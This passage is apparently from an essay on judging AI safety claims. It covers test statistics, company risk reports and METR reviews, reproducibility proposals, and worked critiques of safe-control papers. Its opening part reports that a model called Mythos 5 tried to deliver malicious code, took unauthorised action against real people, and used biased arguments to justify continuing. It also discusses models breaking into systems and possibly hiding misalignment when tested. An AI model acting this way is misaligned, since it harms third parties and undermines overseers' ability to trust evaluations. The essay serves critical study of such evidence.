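| Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code | Runs of 100 simulated challenges | 60% |
| Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real people or organisations (9 runs) | 43 runs of one challenge | 21% |
| Any model did so (10 runs) | 122 runs of the same challenge | 8% |
| Claude models broke into real systems in Anthropic's first search (3 incidents) | About 141,000 test transcripts with possible internet access | 0.002% |
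| Claude models did so in its wider search (4 incidents) | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 0.0000008% |

The last row is as misleading as the first, because in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to break into anything. Only 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look. Searches can also miss incidents, as Anthropic's first search did. None of the five figures measures how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use.

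The safeguards in the test also have to match those in normal use. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI said the test conditions do not reflect how Mythos 5 is used commercially. But the article adds that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only and without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, its generally available counterpart. Testing without those classifiers is therefore closer to Mythos 5's normal use than to Fable 5's. Matching the version is also hard for a company that builds on someone else's model. Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier can change the model without notice, after which the old test results no longer describe the current product.

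Counting the models that misbehave can also exaggerate a finding. Järviniemi and colleagues correctly report that six of the eight models sometimes tried to deliver malicious code, but the rates for those six ranged from 60% down to 0.3%.

Words for mental states need their own evidence. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and others warned that research on AI "scheming" should not repeat the faults of the 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied heavily on anecdotes and too readily saw human traits in animals. Järviniemi and colleagues write that Mythos 5 probably engages in "motivated reasoning", and they support this with more than anecdotes. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument about whether the maintainer was real. One is that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant shows that the maintainer is an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Mythos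 5 used these arguments more than any other model tested, including less capable ones, and they always favoured the conclusion that let it continue.

This is good evidence of a one-sided error but weaker evidence of a motive. The researchers partly acknowledge this when they call the motivation difficult to analyse. They also knew the maintainer was real when they drew up the list, and people notice bad arguments more easily when they know the conclusion is false.

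Navaie writes that, because advanced models may hide unsafe behaviour, passing a test "may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment". This is true only if deceptive models pass more often than honest ones. Suppose 10% of models are deceptive and always pass, while honest models pass 95% of the time. A pass then raises the probability of deception from 10% to about 10.5%. If honest models also always pass, a pass is no evidence either way. If someone counts failures as misalignment and passes as concealment, no test result could contradict their theory.

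### Company risk reports and their reviewers

Developers combine test results with other evidence in risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its case as a chain of numbered claims, which makes it easier to examine than a conclusion alone. One claim is that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It rests on four supporting claims, none stronger than "unlikely". These draw on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, how Anthropic trained the models in question, and its alignment tests.

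Several moderate pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion, but only if they do not all fail for the same reason. In a hypothetical case, a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and a test catches 80% of misaligned models and never fails an aligned one. Passing the test lowers the chance of misalignment to 4.8%. Passing a second, equally accurate test with independent errors lowers it to 1%. If the second test misses exactly the same models as the first, the chance stays at 4.8%. If a misaligned model would recognise both tests and behave well in them, passing both leaves the chance at 20%.

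To its credit, Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Readers still need to know how much the conclusion would change if that were true.

The overall ratings are more cautious than many headlines. A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), notes that the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low".

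METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. In its February report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, as it explained in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR therefore found that the report overclaimed, but the risk may still have been very low.

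In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with the August report that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one difference between the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording would also have been true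 of a factor of 1.1, so readers couldn't tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

Reviewers can report only what their terms allow. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section of the August report for METR under different terms from their colleagues, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR had the widest access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which also lost the most evidence to redaction.

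| Review | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment section | The internal report only | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions; feedback led to minor changes |
| Automated R&D section | The private report and much other private data | Redact non-public information | METR describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |
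| Acceleration assessment | Extensive private data | Redact non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic said the heavy redactions in the acceleration assessment were meant to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a reasonable motive. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. But readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust, and METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

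If a company can veto a review, the public never learns of the ones it blocks, so a favourable review is weaker evidence than the same review from someone who was free to publish a harsh one. Under Anthropic's newer arrangement with METR, announced in October 2026, six METR staff have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot stop them from publishing. A short statement about redactions also helps. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise.

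### Claims that shrink when the evidence stays secret

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, want a conference to enforce a similar discipline. They are concerned with published statements that a highly capable model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected. A bare score does not count, but a score used to justify releasing the model does. They give five types of claim and the evidence that developers typically withhold:

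| Type of claim | Example | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | The prompts, the instructions to raters and the reason for the threshold |
| Effect of alignment training | Training cut toxic answers by 80% | The system that scored answers during training, and the evaluation code |
| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no dangerous help with weapons | The test procedure and the reason for the threshold |
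| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of attempts to get round its rules | The attempts and the scoring rules |
| Risk summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | A clear method and independent access |

They argue that in most of machine learning, more important results face stronger demands for openness, while in AI safety the reverse is often true. Their ratings of openness for each kind of claim are broad judgements, not counts. The METR reviews still fit the pattern, because the evidence behind a conclusion about catastrophic risk was among the hardest to publish.

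Under the proposal, authors would attach a claim inventory to their paper. For each safety claim, it would state which version of the model they tested, in what environment, with which safeguards, and what remains uncertain. The strength of the claim would then depend on who can inspect the evidence:

- If anyone can inspect and rerun the test, the authors may make an ordinary scientific claim.
- If release would be dangerous but a confidential panel can inspect the evidence, the claim may be strong but must be qualified.
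- If nobody outside can inspect it, the authors may mention the result as background, but may not use it to conclude that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

Under this rule, developers can keep dangerous material secret, such as prompts that draw out instructions for a weapon, but they can't use the secrecy to strengthen their claims. The rule would put METR's acceleration assessment in the middle group, because qualified outsiders saw the evidence and the public did not.

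Critics may object that companies will publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit important work to NeurIPS because they value the legitimacy of peer review. This is probably true of many research papers, but a company can publish a risk report on its own website. Vishwarupe and colleagues also acknowledge that the pool of qualified reviewers is small and overlaps with the companies under review. They would limit the confidential panel to unaffiliated academics and staff of national AI safety institutes, and start with at most five papers a year.

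Rerunning a test does not make it valid. If a benchmark mostly measures general capability, or if the model recognises it every time, other researchers will get the same misleading score. Access to the prompts still helps because readers can see what the test involves, as Chouldechova and colleagues did with the request for dating-app tips.

The proposal includes an invented example, a paper whose title announces that training has reduced a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "Below Critical Capability Threshold". According to the inventory, the claim rests on only 2,400 private prompts, which testers gave to the model offline and without the tools an agent would have. The inventory also records that nobody estimated how often the judge was wrong, measured how real use differs from the test, or controlled for the model recognising the test. The title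 reflects none of these limits. Readers of medical abstracts took little notice of an added section on limitations, so the title and abstract have to be narrowed along with the claim. A title such as "Stayed below our threshold on 2,400 offline prompts" would be adequate.

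## How to read a paper that claims a guarantee

When a title claims more than the paper proves, readers can work out the narrower claim themselves. The nine questions below follow the order in which the answers usually appear in a paper.

| Question | Where the answer usually is |
|---|---|
| What does the headline claim, word for word? | The title, the abstract and the end of the introduction |
| Which theorem, table or test supports it? | The list of contributions, then the theorem or table itself |
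| What are the property, cases, assumptions, probability and system? | The problem statement, the definitions and the opening words of the theorem |
| Is the algorithm in the proof the one the authors ran? | The implementation details, often in an appendix |
| Did the authors check the assumptions for the systems they tested? | The experimental set-up |
| What share of cases does the result cover? | The main results, plus any note on timeouts, abstentions or exclusions |
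| Who has tried to break it? | The evaluation section, then later papers that cite this one |
| What observation would show that the claim is false? | Seldom stated; the reader works it out from the definitions |
| What is the strongest sentence the result supports? | The reader writes it and compares it with the headline |

It helps to copy down the headline claim before reading the theorem, because afterwards it is easy to remember the claim as more careful than it was. Searching for "in practice", "approximate", "relaxation" and "heuristic" can help a reader find where the program departs from the proof. A reader can also search for each constant that the theorem's assumptions need. If the experiments never give a constant's value, the authors probably did not check the assumption that depends on it.

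An assumption can also be so strong that the theorem adds nothing. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a prize-winning 2022 paper on training models with private data. Nicholas Carlini and others replied to the 2022 paper that one assumption in its proof was stronger than the result.

Asking what observation would refute a claim exposes claims that are too vague to test. In 2020 Carlini complained that the inventors of InstaHide, a method for hiding private training data, called it private without defining the word. He argued that nobody could break the claim because there was no definition for an attack to violate.

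Some of these questions have better support than others. Counts of spin in medical abstracts support reading past the abstract, and the record of broken defences supports asking who has attacked a new one. The question about the algorithm in the proof rests on individual cases, such as constrained policy optimisation, rather than a count of how often proof and program differ. The advice to fill in the slots, look for a refuting observation and rewrite the headline rests on judgement. Nobody has tested the nine questions as a set, and the Japanese doctors who had attended a workshop on evidence-based medicine were no better at spotting overstated conclusions than those who had not.

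### A controller with learned certificates

In *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (2020), Jin, Wang and colleagues train a controller together with two functions. One is a barrier function, which keeps the system out of unsafe states if the function meets the barrier conditions everywhere. The other, which they call Lyapunov-like, is meant to show that the system approaches a goal. In the abstract, they promise a policy "guaranteed to be both provably safe and goal-reaching".

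The supporting theorem is conditional. If a controller has a valid function of each kind, it is safe and reaches the goal. The paper's first example, a pendulum with a motor at its pivot, fills the slots as follows.

| Slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | The pendulum never enters a state with a norm between 2.5 and 3, where the state is its angle and angular speed |
| Cases | Every starting state with a norm of at most 2, for all future time |
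| Assumptions | The pendulum obeys the stated equation exactly, and both learned functions meet their conditions in every state |
| Probability | 1 |
| System | A controller that multiplies the angle and the speed by two learned numbers and adds the results |

The ideal training procedure penalises the worst violation of each condition, so a penalty of zero would mean that the barrier function is valid. Finding the worst violation takes too much computation, so Jin and colleagues penalise an average over 500 sampled states in their experiments. States that meet a condition comfortably can then cancel out states that break it. They acknowledge that a separate check is necessary because training alone does not guarantee valid functions.

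The paper checks its conditions by testing spaced points with a margin. This method is sound if the margin is at least L times τ, where L is the limit on how fast a condition can change and τ is the largest distance from any state to a tested point. The experiments use 500 points per set and a margin of 0.0001, but the paper reports no value for L.

If 500 points are spread evenly over the pendulum's states, they are about 0.35 apart, so a state can be 0.25 from the nearest one. A margin of 0.0001 is then large enough only if the tested quantity changes by at most 0.0004 per unit of distance. The paper's drone example has six state dimensions, so 500 points allow fewer than three values along each. Jin and colleagues also report that margins from 0.1 down to 0.00001 all led to the same learned functions, but they cannot choose the margin freely because L and τ determine it.

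If the functions were valid, the result would cover every permitted starting state. If they aren't shown to be valid, the evidence is the simulated runs in the plots. Those runs do show that the barrier function helps. For a cart balancing a pole, four of five runs crossed the unsafe region when the controller was trained with only the Lyapunov-like function. None did from the same five starting states when it was trained with both functions.

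The paper reports no search for starting states that lead to failure. A single run from a permitted start into the unsafe region would refute the safety claim, and the appendix contains everything needed to look for one. With α for the angle in radians, α′ for its speed and u for the motor's torque, the pendulum follows

> α″ = −10 sin α − 0.1α′ + u, where u = 2.0120α − 2.1343α′.

Suppose the pendulum starts at rest at an angle of 2 radians. Its norm is exactly 2, so the start is permitted. Solving the equation numerically gives this path:

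| Time (seconds) | Angle | Speed | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.86 | −1.03 | 2.13 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | −1.83 | 2.37 |
| 0.75 | 0.97 | −2.36 | 2.55 |

The norm passes 2.5, so the pendulum enters the unsafe region. The paper's own theorem then implies that no valid barrier function can exist for this controller. A misprint in the two learned numbers might explain this. The paper has at least one other slip, since its theorem on reaching the goal refers to a barrier function instead of the Lyapunov-like one. If the numbers are right, an invalid function passed the check at 500 points.

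At most, the paper supports a headline like "Training with two certificate functions kept the plotted runs of four simulated systems out of unsafe states". "Guaranteed" and "provably" overclaim because nobody showed that the theorem's condition held. The safety theorem is still correct, and learning the controller and the barrier function together was a useful idea, which Zhao and colleagues combined with a proper verifier in the same year.

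### Safe learning with sampled models

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deals with an agent that has to stay safe while it learns how its actions affect its surroundings. The abstract makes two claims, and each needs its own support. The first is that "under regularity conditions" the method has "high-probability guarantees of safety throughout learning". The second is that it explores safely in experiments, both in simulation and on a real robot.

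The theorem supports the first claim. The agent draws M random candidate models of how its surroundings behave. It uses a policy only if the policy's expected cost is at most d − Δ under every candidate, where d is the cost limit and Δ is a safety margin. Suppose one candidate is so close to reality that the expected cost under it differs from the true one by at most Δ. Then

> true expected cost ≤ cost under the close candidate + Δ ≤ (d − Δ) + Δ = d.

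The agent doesn't need to know which candidate is the close one, because the policy has to pass under all of them.

| Slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | The policy's expected total cost is at most d |
| Cases | Every policy used during learning, and the final one |
| Assumptions | Random disturbances follow a bell curve; the error in a known starting model has a norm below a known bound; some policy is safe, with room to spare, under every model that the bound allows |
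| Probability | At least 1 − 2δ, for all episodes together |
| System | An algorithm that draws enough candidates and solves each optimisation problem exactly |

The property is an average over episodes, so it has the weaknesses that expected-cost limits always have. Vignola and colleagues state in an appendix that they do not guarantee a cost below d in every run, and in the conclusion they leave per-state limits to future work. The abstract mentions the probability and says there are "regularity conditions", but that is a mild name for the last two assumptions. Readers would expect it to mean something like smoothness, not a policy already known to be safe. Engineers also rarely know the kind of bound on the norm that this guarantee and the Mars rover's both need.

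The abstract also claims a "near-optimal" policy. In the theorem, this means close to the best policy that the agent can reach from its known safe policies through a continuous series of safe ones. There may be a better policy that the agent could reach only by passing through unsafe ones, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it.

The number of candidates is where the experiments depart most clearly from the theorem, which requires

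> M ≥ log δ / log(1 − p).

Here p is a proven lower limit on the chance that one random candidate is close enough to reality everywhere. The main simulations use M = 30 candidates. With δ = 0.01, which gives a 98% guarantee, that is enough only if p is at least 14%. But p falls exponentially with both the number of state variables and the square of the bound on the norm. With two state variables and a bound of 2, a value invented for illustration, p is at most 1.8%, so the theorem would require at least 250 candidates. The paper acknowledges that the required number can be large and reports that far fewer were enough in practice.

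The simulations differ from the theorem in other ways too. They replace the strict cost limit with a penalty for exceeding it, and they draw fresh randomness at each step instead of following one candidate model throughout. Vignola and colleagues say their theory does not cover the second change. To see whether it mattered, they tested a version that keeps each candidate model fixed, as the proof requires, and observed no violations in either version. In the main text they call the results "consistent with our theory", which is fair but could lead readers to think that the theorem covers the program.

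For the second claim, they used a remote-controlled race car that had to drive round an obstacle made of tyres. This version replaces the candidate models with five neural networks, and they describe it as a heuristic that the theorems don't cover. They first calibrated it on 25,000 recorded steps of real driving under a safe policy. That makes it more plausible that the starting model is good, but doesn't prove a bound on its error.

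The limit applies to the kinetic energy the car loses in collisions, and it allows minor contact with the tyres. The plotted result is the average across three repetitions of 75 learning episodes each, and it stayed within the limit. "Safe" on the real car therefore means that the average collision energy was low, not that the car never hit anything.

The tests could expose an unsafe method, which the Mars rover experiment could not. A simpler version that applied the cost limit only to the average model exceeded the limit on both simulated tasks. But the tests are the authors' own and cover only a few tasks.

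The theorem would be hard to refute by experiment. A policy can exceed the limit in one episode and still meet it on average, and the guarantee allows an occasional training run to include a policy whose average is over the limit. Refuting the theorem would take many complete runs that meet the assumptions, with more than a fraction 2δ of them using such a policy. The claim about the car is much easier to refute, since anyone with similar equipment could repeat the experiment and measure the collisions.

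The first headline is accurate with one small change: "Under strong prior knowledge, an idealised algorithm keeps expected cost within its limit throughout learning, with high probability." The second becomes "Practical versions also kept average cost within the limit in our simulations and on a race car." Both are close to the abstract. The word "safety" most needs explanation, and the appendix explains it correctly.

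### Checklists and automated review

NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist, starting with whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. NeurIPS's 2026 *Paper Checklist* guidance adds that claims should match how far the results can be expected to generalise. According to the instructions reprinted in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), organisers reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing, and reviewers see the answers.

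The checklist item on claims asks the right question, but the people who wrote the abstract are the ones who answer it. Another item asks whether each theoretical result comes with its full set of assumptions and a complete proof. Researchers who prove a conditional theorem can truthfully answer yes and still leave the condition out of the abstract, so most overclaims have to be caught by the item on claims.

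The best evidence on help with the checklist comes from a trial at NeurIPS 2024, reported in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024). The trial offered authors an assistant built on the language model GPT-4. It compared each checklist answer with the paper and suggested improvements, which only the authors saw. The assistant received 234 submissions, including two each for 40 papers.

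More than 70% of the 78 people who answered a survey afterwards found the assistant useful, and a similar share said they would revise their paper or their answers. In written comments, 20 of 52 respondents complained that it was inaccurate and 14 that it was too strict. Authors who submitted twice tended to write much longer justifications the second time.

These results measure satisfaction and effort. The trial had no comparison group, and Goldberg and colleagues do not claim that the assistant caused the changes. Authors volunteered, and those who liked the tool may have been more willing to answer the survey. A longer justification on the checklist also doesn't help a reader who sees only the abstract.

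Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether authors could cheat by using AI to rewrite their justifications, and found that the assistant's assessments became significantly more lenient. Current models are much better than GPT-4 and would probably make fewer mistakes, but authors can also use them to rewrite their justifications. A tool that compares the abstract directly with the theorem and experiments, as RIGOURATE does, gives authors less opportunity to influence the assessment through persuasive wording.

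An earlier experiment they describe bears more directly on overclaiming. Researchers wrote ten pairs of abstracts, with one abstract in each pair clearly reporting the stronger result, and varied the language in ways that should not matter. GPT-4 did no better than chance at picking the stronger one. Yet in a separate test it found deliberate errors in more than half of a set of short papers. Both samples were small and the model is now old, so the results are weak evidence about today's tools. They are still a reason to test any automated reviewer on pairs in which the weaker result has the bolder wording.

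### A place to publish corrections

Reviewers have only a few weeks per paper, so some overclaims will get through. Schaeffer and colleagues propose that leading machine-learning conferences create a track for refutations and critiques, with its own peer review and links to the criticized papers. Besides failed replications, the track would accept critiques of papers whose experiments others can reproduce but whose conclusions go too far, as is usually the case with overclaims.

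Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the largest conferences generally have no process for attaching a correction to a published paper. Critics turn to blogs and social media, where few readers of the original will find their criticism. One critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples appeared in a respected online journal and has about 2% as many citations as the original. Such comparisons are only suggestive, since most papers get fewer citations than a famous one, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes.

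Under their proposal, reviewers would ask whether a critique is rigorous, concerns a central claim, helps to correct the record and matters to the field. The original authors would have a chance to reply, which is important because critics make mistakes too. Researchers who reported that an image defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" was not robust later found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims.

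The proposers released *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) as an example of a submission to the proposed critique track. It critiques a paper on min-p sampling, a rule for choosing a language model's next word, that had been selected for a talk at ICLR 2025. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* re-examines the original paper's evidence, reports further experiments with its code, and concludes that the evidence does not support its central claim. Whether the track would reduce overclaiming is unknown, and the proposers suggest starting with a pilot.

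### The costs of suspicion

A result that has conditions can still be useful, which is easy to forget after finding several overclaims. The theorem in the sampled-models paper requires a safe policy to start from and a bound on the model's error. An engineer who has both can use the result, and one who lacks either knows what to work on. The pendulum paper isn't worthless either, since its theorem on safety is sound.

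A limitation should count against a paper only when its headline claim doesn't account for it. Most of the criticisms of the sampled-models paper above come from its own appendix. A reader who marked it down for each disclosed limitation would rate it below a paper that left out the same problems, and authors would learn to disclose less. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) reprints NeurIPS guidelines that instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations.

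Critics can also understate what a system can do. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) collects examples from research on language processing. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that adding a distracting sentence to a passage made the reading-comprehension systems of the time fail badly. The best system scored 39 out of 100 on their harder test. By 2019 a newer one scored 69, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems. Bowman also looked at ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed language models, and none covered a model released after summer 2019.

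Another of his examples is a test set built entirely from questions that a particular model got wrong. Any model that makes mistakes, however rarely, would score zero on a set built this way from its own errors. Low scores on these sets therefore do not show how often a model fails in general.

Bowman's main concern is researchers' credibility. Suppose a company uses a model that works well but treats some groups unfairly. If researchers say that such models understand nothing, managers who can see the model working may also ignore an accurate warning about the unfairness. Bowman also argues that people who underrate current systems will prepare badly for stronger ones. He doesn't measure either harm, but his arguments are plausible, and AI's progress since 2021 has made the second more pressing.

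Asking for the strongest supported sentence guards against both errors, provided the reader takes "strongest" seriously. The lack of a certificate at a given radius does not show that a model is easy to fool, and a theorem's failure to cover a program does not show that the program is unsafe.
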